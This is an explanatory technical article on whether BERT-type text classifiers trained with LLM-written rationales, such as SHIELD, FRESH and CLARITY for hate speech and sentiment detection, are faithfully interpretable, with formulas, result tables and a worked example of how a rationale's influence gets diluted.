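# Training encoder classifiers on LLM-written rationales, and whether the resulting interpretability holds

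## What the pipelines are and what would make them interpretable

Text classification means giving a text a label from a fixed list, such as hateful or not, real news or fake, positive or negative. Since 2018 the standard tool has been a mid-sized neural network of the BERT family, trained on texts labelled by humans. Such a network takes little compute to run and is often accurate, but it outputs only a probability for each label, without an explanation. Large language models (LLMs), the much bigger systems behind chatbots, can write explanations, and several research groups have combined the two. An LLM writes a rationale for each text, meaning a stated reason for a label. The smaller network then trains with the rationale as its only input, as an extra input, or as a target to reproduce.

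Developers often call the resulting classifier interpretable. Some argue that the rationale must explain the prediction because it comes first. Others run a tool that highlights influential words and point out that those words make sense. Whether either argument holds depends on what the classifier receives as input and what its training rewards.

### The encoder classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the network on which the others build. The network cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a classification token, CLS, at the front. A stack of layers then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer mixes in information from the tokens on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million. Before any classification,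 Devlin and colleagues trained the network on books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the tokens and having it predict them. The final vector of the CLS token, 768 numbers long in the smaller version, represents the whole text. An encoder classifier maps this vector to label probabilities and does not generate text.

The mapping takes one extra layer. Call the CLS vector C, and give each label k its own weight vector W_k of the same length. The probability of label k for a text x is then

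p(k | x) = exp(C · W_k) / Σ_j exp(C · W_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Training adjusts the label weights, and usually all the parameters beneath them, to lower the cross-entropy loss over n labelled texts:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of text i. A text whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.1 adds 2.30. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so any pattern in the input that raises the probability of the correct label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would accept that pattern as a reason. Adding a rationale to the input gives the classifier more text to use but doesn't change how the loss is calculated.

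### Why people still train these classifiers

An LLM can also assign the label itself, from a prompt, but the smaller network has often done better where thousands of labelled texts exist. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting*, Adam, Maier and Kogler (2026) compared the two approaches on sentences from 440 climate articles in two Austrian newspapers. One task was to decide whether a sentence presents a threat, and the other whether it presents a solution. A German BERT model, fine-tuned on 4,139 sentences for threats and 6,587 for solutions, reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.83 on both tasks. The LLM, Llama 4 Maverick, reached 0.78, even though its prompt included the coding rules, eight worked examples and the full article, while BERT had only the preceding sentence for context. BERT's lead may be overstated, because sentences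 from the same article could appear in both the training and test sets. The prompt also told the LLM to write a short reason before each label, and in "a fair number of cases" the reason contradicted the label, which suggests that such reasons could be poor training data.

Cost and speed favour the encoder more clearly. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT-type models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AG News, a benchmark of four news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 and the best LLM 91.4. A million requests cost at most about $10 with an encoder and at least $276 with an LLM. On IMDB film reviews, the best LLM set-up scored higher than the best encoder, 96.5 to 94.8, but cost $2,120 against $33. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Rodrigues and Vas timed a fine-tuned encoder at 2.4 milliseconds per request and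 Claude Haiku at 981. The encoder was also more accurate on a narrow set of flight queries (95.9% against 84.1%), and the two tied on a broader benchmark with 150 intents. El Assadi and Muennighoff (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, likewise found that models that turn texts into vectors outperformed LLMs on classification, and that an LLM of comparable overall quality could cost 1,431 times as much.

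When labels are scarce, LLM-based methods outperform fine-tuned encoders instead. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.642 for a prompted LLM and at most 0.450 for plain fine-tuned encoders, using about 1,000 labelled sentences and nine unevenly distributed labels. Adding synthetic reviews written by an LLM and reweighting the loss closed most of that gap. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) reports a larger gap on data from the retailer Flipkart. With about three labelled examples per class, RoBERTa, a BERT variant, scored 31.8 and an LLM-based method scored 70.2, although RoBERTa had led by 81.7 to 76.7 when trained on all the labels.

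Most of these LLMs are no longer the strongest available, so the accuracy gaps may have narrowed. In a newer test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with a "typed decision model", a commercial system that answers a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option and needs no training. The system matched the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. With 500 training labels, a fine-tuned encoder closed a median 59% of the gap between the untrained system and the published method. Fine-tuning an LLM with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. Training on labels therefore still improves accuracy, but the encoder is no longer the most accurate model to train, and the main reasons to use one in late 2026 are price and speed.

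A pipeline that feeds the classifier an LLM's rationale loses much of that advantage because the LLM has to write a rationale for every new text. Interpretability is a large part of the intended benefit.

### One post through the pipeline

*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes SHIELD, a hate speech detector simple enough to follow step by step. An invented post can serve as an example: "Everyone from that town is vermin. Keep them out."

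GPT-3.5 first receives the post, with instructions to act as a content moderation bot and list the rationales, derogatory language and cuss words that promote a hateful sentiment. For this post, it might return "vermin" as derogatory language, no cuss words, and the rationale "compares the people of a town to vermin and calls for their exclusion".

Two encoders then work side by side. HateBERT, a version of BERT with further training on Reddit messages from communities suspended for hateful content, turns the post into one CLS vector. An ordinary BERT turns the LLM's lists into another. SHIELD joins the vectors end to end, which gives 1,536 numbers, and passes them through two small layers to get a probability p that the post is hateful. Training leaves the BERT that encodes the lists frozen and adjusts everything else. The loss is the two-label form of cross-entropy, with y = 1 for a hateful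 post and y = 0 for any other:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) )

(The formula in the paper lacks the first yᵢ, presumably a slip.)

If the output is p = 0.94, the post adds about 0.06 to the total loss. The last layers could have computed 0.94 from both vectors, from the post's alone, or from the rationale's alone, and the loss would be the same. Another problem is that the prompt tells the LLM to "respond with non-hateful if there are none", so the "rationale" for a harmless post may be only the name of the label.

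### Three designs

The possible pipelines are easiest to compare as causal diagrams. X is the original text, R is the rationale, and Y is the label the classifier predicts. An arrow from one to another means that changing the first can directly change the second at prediction time.

```
Rationale-only       X → R → Y

Fused                X → R → Y
                     X ────→ Y

Training-target      X → Y
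                     X → R
```

In the rationale-only design, the classifier receives R and never X, so X can affect the prediction only through the rationale, and the classifier loses any information the rationale leaves out. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give the example of a question about what people want when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, makes sense alongside the question, but a model that reads only the rationale and the options has to guess what the question was. On one version of this commonsense dataset, a model given human rationales without the questions scored 68.6%, while a model given both the rationales and the questions scored 80.8%.

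Wiegreffe and colleagues also repeat an older objection, that nobody can write a reason for a label before choosing the label. If so, the LLM makes most of the decision while it writes R. The encoder then does little more than recover that decision from R, and studying the encoder explains only the last and easiest step.

SHIELD is a fused design, meaning that its classifier receives both the post and the rationale. This restores information that the rationale leaves out, but it also opens the direct path from X to Y. Training may then lead to bypass, where the classifier predicts from the post and makes little or no use of the rationale. The diagram shows that both paths exist, but experiments are needed to measure how much each contributes.

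In the training-target design, the network learns to predict the label and to reproduce or match the rationale, but it takes no rationale as input when it predicts. The LLM is not needed after training, so this design keeps the encoder's low running cost. The rationales may well have shaped the network's parameters, but there is no arrow from R to Y, so editing a post's rationale cannot change that post's label. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who studied text-generating models that output a label and a rationale together, warn that a large network may learn both tasks well "without having to rely on shared information in its parameters".

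R takes two forms. An extractive rationale consists of words copied from the input, such as "vermin" in the post above. A free-text rationale consists of newly written sentences; *From outputs to insights*, a survey by Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), calls it abstractive. Some reasons can't be stated by copying words from the input. In one item from the data of Wiegreffe and colleagues, a child is laughing in a swing with a woman behind her, and the question is whether it follows that a young mother is playing with her daughter. It doesn't, and the rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." But free text also lets a writer add claims that the input does not support, or name the label outright. An extractive rationale leaves less room for either, though the choice of words can still hint at the label.

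### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. People who judge these systems often confuse the two, concluding that a rationale explains the prediction because it seems sensible. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

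Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to these systems. First, human judgement of an explanation, including agreement with human-written rationales, measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Second, a claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" still needs checking. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, is less strict. It treats models that predict from extracted snippets alone as inherently faithful, because the builder knows which words the predictor read. But the builder doesn't know from this how the predictor used those words or why the extractor chose them, so Jacovi and Goldberg's caution applies here too.

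For rationales without such a guarantee, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the rationale, a part of that input. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that deleting the rationale lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, so the rationale mattered. For sufficiency, lower values are better, and a value near zero means that the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale, which would be unexpected if the prediction depended on it.

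DeYoung and colleagues wrote the formulas for extractive rationales, but they also work for a fused design if x stands for the post and the LLM's rationale together. Suppose the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.94 with both, 0.91 with the post alone and 0.60 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.91 = 0.03 and sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34. Removing the rationale barely changes the probability, and the rationale alone produces a much lower one, which looks like bypass. If the probability had fallen to 0.50 without the rationale, comprehensiveness would have been 0.44, and the claim that the classifier uses the rationale would have much stronger support.

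The same measures apply to attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses that model's weights as the word scores. SHAP scores a word by the average change in the output when that word is added to different combinations of the other words. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports that both methods typically take thousands of classifier runs per text.

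ERASER's results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by LIME and by attention, the weights a network uses to mix its tokens. The attention ranking agreed better with human annotators, with an agreement score of 0.244 against 0.208 for LIME. Yet deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, barely more than deleting random words (0.029). Deleting LIME's highest-ranked words lowered it by 0.213.

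Deletion tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that the parts of an input contribute independently, but a post and its rationale seldom do. In the example above, both contain "vermin", so a classifier that reads both may stay confident when either one is removed. Low comprehensiveness is therefore evidence of bypass, not proof. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with tests that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems the only workable standard here.

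### Three questions to ask of each system

Interpretability depends partly on whether the rationale reflects the text, which is the arrow from the text (X) to the rationale (R). If the LLM describes a threat of violence that the post does not contain, a classifier that relies on that rationale has a bad reason for its prediction, however closely it follows the rationale. Tests on the classifier alone cannot detect this error because it occurs before the classifier runs.

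The arrow from R to Y represents the classifier's use of the rationale, and deleting the rationale is one way to test it. A counterfactual test is often more informative. It replaces the rationale with one that supports another label, leaves the post unchanged, and checks whether the prediction changes to match the new rationale. If the prediction stays the same, the classifier is probably relying on the post.

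A classifier may rely on a label that the rationale gives away instead of the reasons it offers, a failure known as label leakage. Given the rationale "This post is hateful because it mentions a town," a classifier that has learned to look for the word "hateful" will classify the post correctly, even though the reason is worthless. It will also pass the counterfactual test, since the replacement rationale would presumably say "not hateful" and the prediction would flip. Detecting label leakage therefore requires a separate control. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) provides one by grouping explanations according to whether a model can guess the label from the explanation alone, then measuring within each group how much the explanation improves prediction beyond the text alone.

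## FRESH: a classifier that sees only the rationale

The surest way to make a classifier use a rationale is to give it only the rationale as input. Researchers were building such systems before BERT. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), one network, the generator, selects words from a text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. The two networks train together on labelled texts, without annotated rationales, and penalties keep the selection short and mostly contiguous. But the choice to keep or drop each word is discrete, which makes the networks hard to train, and results can vary widely between runs.

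In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) instead trained the parts separately. Later work has borrowed the claim that their system, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), is "faithful by construction". The papers on SHIELD and TARGE, a similar hate speech detector, cite FRESH even though their classifiers also read the whole post.

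### Three models in a row

FRESH starts with a support model, an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the full texts and used only to score words. Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of score: the attention from the CLS token to each word in the second-to-last layer, and the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in a word's vector.

An extractor then cuts the text down to k words, either the k highest-scoring words or the k consecutive words with the highest total score. For the nine-word post about the town, a budget of 20% leaves two words. Suppose "vermin" scores 0.45, "town" 0.15, "is" 0.08 and "Keep" 0.05. The first rule keeps "town" and "vermin", and the second keeps "is vermin".

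The third model is a new BERT classifier trained on the extracted words and the correct labels. It never receives the rest of the text, during training or afterwards.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets. They matched k to the average length of human rationales where those existed and otherwise used 20%. The scores below are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the labels. The last two columns give the best variant of each method.

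| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training (2016 design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | News topic | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | Reported effect of a medical treatment | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movies | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
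| MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Seeing only the rationale lowers the score slightly on three datasets and much more on SST, where a typical sentence keeps only three or four words and the error nearly doubles. On Movies the score drops by one point, but the rationale is 30% of the review, on average more than 200 words, which is long for an explanation. FRESH also varied much less between runs than joint training. Over five runs on SST with unbroken spans, it scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the jointly trained system ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

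Reading less text need not lower accuracy. In *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), a BERT model trained on full MultiRC passages improved from 68% to 74% accuracy when it was given only the sentences that humans had marked as relevant. At least on that dataset, a better extractor could make the rationale-only classifier more accurate than one that reads the full passage.

### What the guarantee covers

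Write e(x) for the words that the extractor keeps from text x, and p for the final classifier. The prediction is

ŷ = p(e(x))

If FRESH extracts the same words from two texts, it gives them the same prediction, however much the rest of the texts differs. (On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the classifier also reads the question, so the question must be the same too.) This is an advantage over highlighting words in an ordinary BERT classifier, where a high score on "vermin" may partly reflect the words around it. FRESH deletes the words it didn't extract before the second BERT runs. Researchers still rely on this property. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), which trains small BERT models with help from a larger model's selections, describes such designs as guaranteed to be faithful.

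The guarantee applies only to the classifier p, because the extractor still depends on the full text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is correlated with negative reviews in the training data, and the extractor has learned to imitate human rationales. It may infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which looks like a more plausible reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then flip the prediction, even though the classifier never saw "Iran".

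Something similar could happen in FRESH if its scores don't reflect what the support model relied on, and Jain and colleagues say the scores don't have to. Their attention scores are a particular worry because attention did so poorly in ERASER's deletion test.

Jain and colleagues admit that they can't readily say why FRESH selects a span or how the classifier uses it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports discouraging evidence about selection in two jointly trained systems. When replacing a single word with a synonym left the predicted label unchanged, the selected words still changed in 34% of cases for one system and 23% for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match selections to the original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. FRESH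 might be more stable, but its extractor also takes its scores from a network that is hard to inspect.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 items from each of two datasets using only the extracted words. They labelled 92% of film reviews correctly from FRESH's unbroken spans and 84% from random spans of the same length. On MultiRC they labelled 69% and 65% correctly, too small a difference to be reliable with 100 items. The film-review result is modest evidence that the spans are plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses them as a person would.

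### How the choice of words can carry the label

Zheng and colleagues construct the worst case by hand. They start with a sentiment classifier that reads full texts, and add a selector that keeps the first word of a review if the classifier outputs "positive" and the first two words if it outputs "negative". A second classifier can then recover the predicted label by counting words. It reads only the rationale and should be as accurate as the first classifier, yet the rationale explains nothing. In a less obvious version, the selector keeps the three words that best fit the sentiment the first classifier chose. A reader would find these words sensible, but the first classifier, which is still a black box, has already made the decision.

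Joint training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly with a single pixel selected per image. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can recognise the digit itself and then pick a pixel whose position stands for it. They also prove that the best solution for a jointly trained pair selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises longer selections.

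The proposed check, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with an evaluator trained on random subsets of the input. Because the subsets are random, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. If it does much worse than the original predictor on the same selections, the choice of features probably encoded the label.

FRESH is less prone to encoding the label in its choice of words, because its extractor gets no reward for helping the final classifier. But the classifier will still use any pattern that predicts the label. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for such a code by training another network to predict each system's decisions from the positions of the kept words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network predicted the jointly trained system's decisions 69.1% of the time and FRESH's 54.2%. On AG News, where chance is 25%,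 the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. These results are at most evidence of a weak code in FRESH, since part of the signal may come from the text's length, which the positions also reveal, and the classifier may not use the signal.

A selector can also leak the label more subtly, through the words it leaves out. Scores that measure support for one label are low for words that count against it, so the selector may drop those words. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital discharge note that reads "denies chest pain". Dropping "denies" could raise the patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. FRESH could drop such words too if its scores favoured the predicted label. SHIELD prompts an LLM to list only what makes a post hateful, which is a similarly one-sided selection.

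### A spurious correlation from clean data

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that selection can create a false clue even when the dataset contains none. Take a pattern T, such as a full stop, that is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). If a generator g happens to keep the full stop more often in positive reviews, then among the selected rationales

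P(Y = positive | T, g) > P(Y = positive)

The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, and joint training then rewards the generator for selecting full stops from positive reviews more often. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the entire rationale for a positive beer review is ".". The example comes from a version of the dataset that Lei and colleagues had already cleaned by hand to remove built-in correlations.

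In their first experiment, the generator kept about 10% of each review and had no incentive to find useful words. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews got about 58% on the same fragments. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews and much of it may be memorisation. The 58% may also be too low, since Carton and colleagues warn that a model trained on full texts can do badly on fragments just because they look unfamiliar.

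The attack test is more convincing. A third network, the attacker, takes a review and selects words that push the predictor towards the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can succeed by selecting a full stop from a negative review. A predictor that relies on real praise is harder to attack, because a negative review often contains none. The attacker succeeded at a high rate against the standard jointly trained system on all three beer datasets.

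The proposed remedy, A2I, turns the attack into training data. For two labels, with a for the attacker and H for cross-entropy, the loss becomes

L = H(Y, p(g(X))) + H([0.5, 0.5], p(a(X)))

The first term is the usual one. The second updates only the predictor, training it to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. With A2I, attack success fell to about 50%, as it would if the predictor were guessing. This shows that the predictor resists the kind of attacker it was trained against, but other codes may survive.

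The selected words also matched the words humans had marked more closely. On reviews of beer appearance, with about 10% of the text kept, the F1 score for overlap rose from 48.8 to 57.8. On reviews of hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The standard system had therefore been highly accurate on hotel service even though its rationales mostly missed the words people considered relevant. These results come from an older type of network, but A2I also helped with BERT, raising a stronger baseline's overlap score on beer appearance from 26.4 to 33.6.

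Liu and colleagues did not run their attack on FRESH, but their inequality can hold for any selector that reads the full text, including an LLM that quotes from it. Training the selector separately removes the feedback that strengthens a false clue, but the classifier can still learn one that is already in the rationales.

### CLARITY: from words to concepts

FRESH does not show how the extracted words lead to the label. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee et al., 2025) presents CLARITY, which adds a layer of concepts between the words and the label. CLARITY selects a span of 5 to 25 tokens, scores it from 0 to 1 on each of a set of concepts, and predicts the label from those scores. It uses 50 concepts for SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and 200 for DBpedia, a topic dataset. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it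 averaged 90.9% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary BERT classifier.

The concept layer lets a user set one concept's score to 0 or 1, leave the others unchanged, and see how far the label probabilities move. Setting the score to 0 tests whether the concept is necessary for the prediction, and setting it to 1 tests whether it is sufficient.

Bailleux and colleagues' results are not encouraging. In four of five examples, changing any one of the top concepts had almost no effect. In the fifth, the probability of "positive" stayed near zero whichever concept they changed. The ten most active concepts also switched on together every time, which suggests that they work as a single unit. The concepts also have no names. In restaurant reviews, "Concept_12" scored 0.87 or 0.88 for food, service, ambience and noise, so a user who sets it to 0 can't tell what idea they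 have removed. Bailleux and colleagues concede that this may make individual concepts less interpretable.

CLARITY also lacks FRESH's guarantee that the prediction depends only on the rationale. It runs the whole text through the encoder before averaging the vectors of the selected tokens, so those vectors contain information from the rest of the text. An optional shortcut passes the full text's CLS vector directly to the last layer. Bailleux and colleagues found that predictions from the full text and from the rationale alone agreed 88% of the time on average. For FRESH's final classifier the figure would be 100%, because it never receives words outside the rationale.

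## SHIELD and TARGE: hate speech detectors that see the post and the rationale

SHIELD borrows FRESH's argument for faithfulness but doesn't restrict the classifier to the rationale. It also gives the classifier the whole post, since context outside the rationale may matter for the label. Nirmal and colleagues still describe the result as "faithful interpretability by design", and TARGE makes much the same claim.

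### The case for SHIELD

In SHIELD, GPT-3.5 only lists rationales and offensive words, and a smaller trained network decides whether the post is hateful. Nirmal and colleagues divided the work this way because GPT-3.5 classifies hate speech poorly. It scored between 58% and 66% on four of their five datasets when asked to label posts after being given one labelled example. They expected it to do better at the narrower task of finding hateful words and phrases, and they checked its lists against human annotations.

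The annotations come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens.

After removing common words such as "the", Nirmal and colleagues found an overlap similarity of 99% between GPT-3.5's words and the human ones, and a Jaccard similarity of 60%. Overlap similarity, as usually defined, is the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The two figures suggest that one list usually contains the other and is about 1.7 times as long. An LLM that copied out the whole post would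 get an overlap similarity of 100% but a Jaccard similarity of only about 23%, so GPT-3.5 was clearly selecting words.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because a plain list of slurs would also do fairly well. Mathew and colleagues report that the three most common content words in the hate speech rationales appear in 30% of all hateful posts. The human annotators also agreed only moderately on which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) puts their agreement at 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with humans is evidence only that GPT-3.5's lists are plausible, since it would be just as high if the classifier never used them.

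The other part of the case is accuracy. Interpretable models often score lower than black boxes, and SHIELD mostly doesn't.

### What the accuracy figures can show

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The second column is the accuracy of always predicting a dataset's more common label, assuming the test posts have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. The last two columns come from a further experiment in which Nirmal and colleagues replaced one of SHIELD's two encoders with RoBERTa.

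| Dataset | Always the commoner label | HateBERT alone | SHIELD | SHIELD with RoBERTa reading the rationale | SHIELD with RoBERTa reading the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAB | 83.7 | 96 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| YouTube | 66.4 | 71 | 70 | 69.3 | 72.2 |
| Reddit | 71.6 | 94 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 84.8 |
| Twitter | 62.4 | 56 | 64 | 56.2 | 67.0 |
| Implicit hate | 65.2 | 78 | 78 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

SHIELD scores within one point of HateBERT on four of the five datasets. This would be expected if the classifier ignored the rationale, but it could also happen if the classifier relied on it, because in the paper's examples GPT-3.5 mostly copies phrases from the post.

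Twitter is the exception, with a gain of eight points. Nirmal and colleagues suggest that the rationales gave the detector a cleaner signal than the noisy posts, and say that this needs more analysis. But HateBERT's 56% is worse than answering "not hateful" every time, which would score about 62.4%, and SHIELD beats that rule by less than two points. Much of the gain may reflect a bad training run for HateBERT. When RoBERTa replaced BERT as the encoder for the rationales, accuracy fell to 56.2%. A frozen RoBERTa may encode short lists badly, but if the content of the rationales caused the gain, I'd expect some of it to remain. The paper gives a single figure for each dataset, with no spread between runs, so chance is hard to rule out.

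The encoder swaps also suggest indirectly that accuracy depends mostly on the post, at least on GAB and Reddit. Changing the encoder that reads the post lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on GAB and almost 10 on Reddit, while changing the one that reads the rationale moved those scores by at most 0.3 points.

### Where the guarantee goes

FRESH's prediction is p(e(x)), a function of the extracted words alone. SHIELD's can be written as

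ŷ = f( h(x), b(r(x)) )

where h is HateBERT, r(x) is GPT-3.5's output for post x, b is the frozen BERT and f is the small network on top. Two posts with identical rationales can get different predictions, because h(x) still differs. Nothing in the construction stops f from giving b(r(x)) almost no weight. Nirmal and colleagues write that they "establish faithfulness by construction" and leave better ways of evaluating it to future work, but it is FRESH's construction that supports the claim, and SHIELD gave that up when it joined the two vectors.

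Another problem is that the LLM still classifies some posts, because it answers "non-hateful" when it finds nothing to list. This weakens Nirmal and colleagues' argument that a simple extraction task keeps the LLM out of the sensitive task of detecting hate speech. The frozen BERT also turns this answer into the same vector every time, which makes it an easy pattern to learn.

How much this reveals about the correct label depends on how often GPT-3.5 is right. If its verdicts here are about as accurate as its one-shot labels, they are wrong for more than a third of the posts on every dataset except GAB. A classifier that copied them would do badly, so training would probably make it rely more on the post. However, the two prompts differ, and the paper doesn't report how often the "non-hateful" answer matched the correct label.

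### A worked example of dilution

A rationale can have little influence on a classifier's predictions even if it always points to the correct label. A model with two inputs shows why.

Let y be +1 for a hateful post and −1 for any other. Reduce the post's vector to one number, t = y, and the rationale's vector to another, r = 0.5y. Both match the label perfectly, but the signal from the rationale is half as large. The classifier computes a score, called the logit,

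z = w_t · t + w_r · r

and converts it to a probability of "hateful", 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A positive logit means "hateful". Write p for the probability of the correct label. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its slopes are

∂L/∂w_t = −(1 − p)

∂L/∂w_r = −0.5(1 − p)

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. Every step therefore adds twice as much to w_t as to w_r. If both weights start at zero, w_r is always half of w_t.

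The rationale has less influence than the text because both its weight and its signal are half as large. For a hateful post, the text contributes w_t to the logit and the rationale contributes 0.5 × 0.5w_t = 0.25w_t, so the rationale's share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

Now keep the post and swap in a rationale for the opposite label. The logit becomes w_t − 0.25w_t = 0.75w_t, which is still positive, so the prediction doesn't change however long training lasts. If training stops when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.94, then w_t = 2.2 and w_r = 1.1, and a hateful post gets these results:

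| Input | Logit | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Post with its own rationale | 2.75 | 0.94 |
| Post alone | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Post with an opposite rationale | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Rationale alone | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The rationale changes this classifier's predicted probability but never reverses the label that the post alone would give. More generally, if the rationale's signal has size a and the post's has size 1, the rationale supplies a² / (1 + a²) of the logit, and an opposite rationale flips the prediction only if a is greater than 1. At a = 0.9, the rationale supplies 45% of the logit, but an opposite rationale still never flips the prediction.

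### Why training does not correct the split

Both slopes contain the factor 1 − p, which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.06 once the correct label has a probability of 0.94, and 0.01 at 0.99. Once the text alone fits the labels, almost no error remains to change the rationale's weight. If w_t is already 4 when w_r is still zero, the factor is 0.018, and the rationale's weight begins to grow about 28 times more slowly than it would if both weights were zero.

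*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if training continues anyway, the weights of a linear classifier that can fit every label approach the direction with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between the two classes for weights of a given overall size. In the example that direction is again 1 to 0.5, so a late-starting rationale would eventually catch up to its 20%. But the approach is logarithmically slow, and practical training stops long before then.

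*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in neural networks. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

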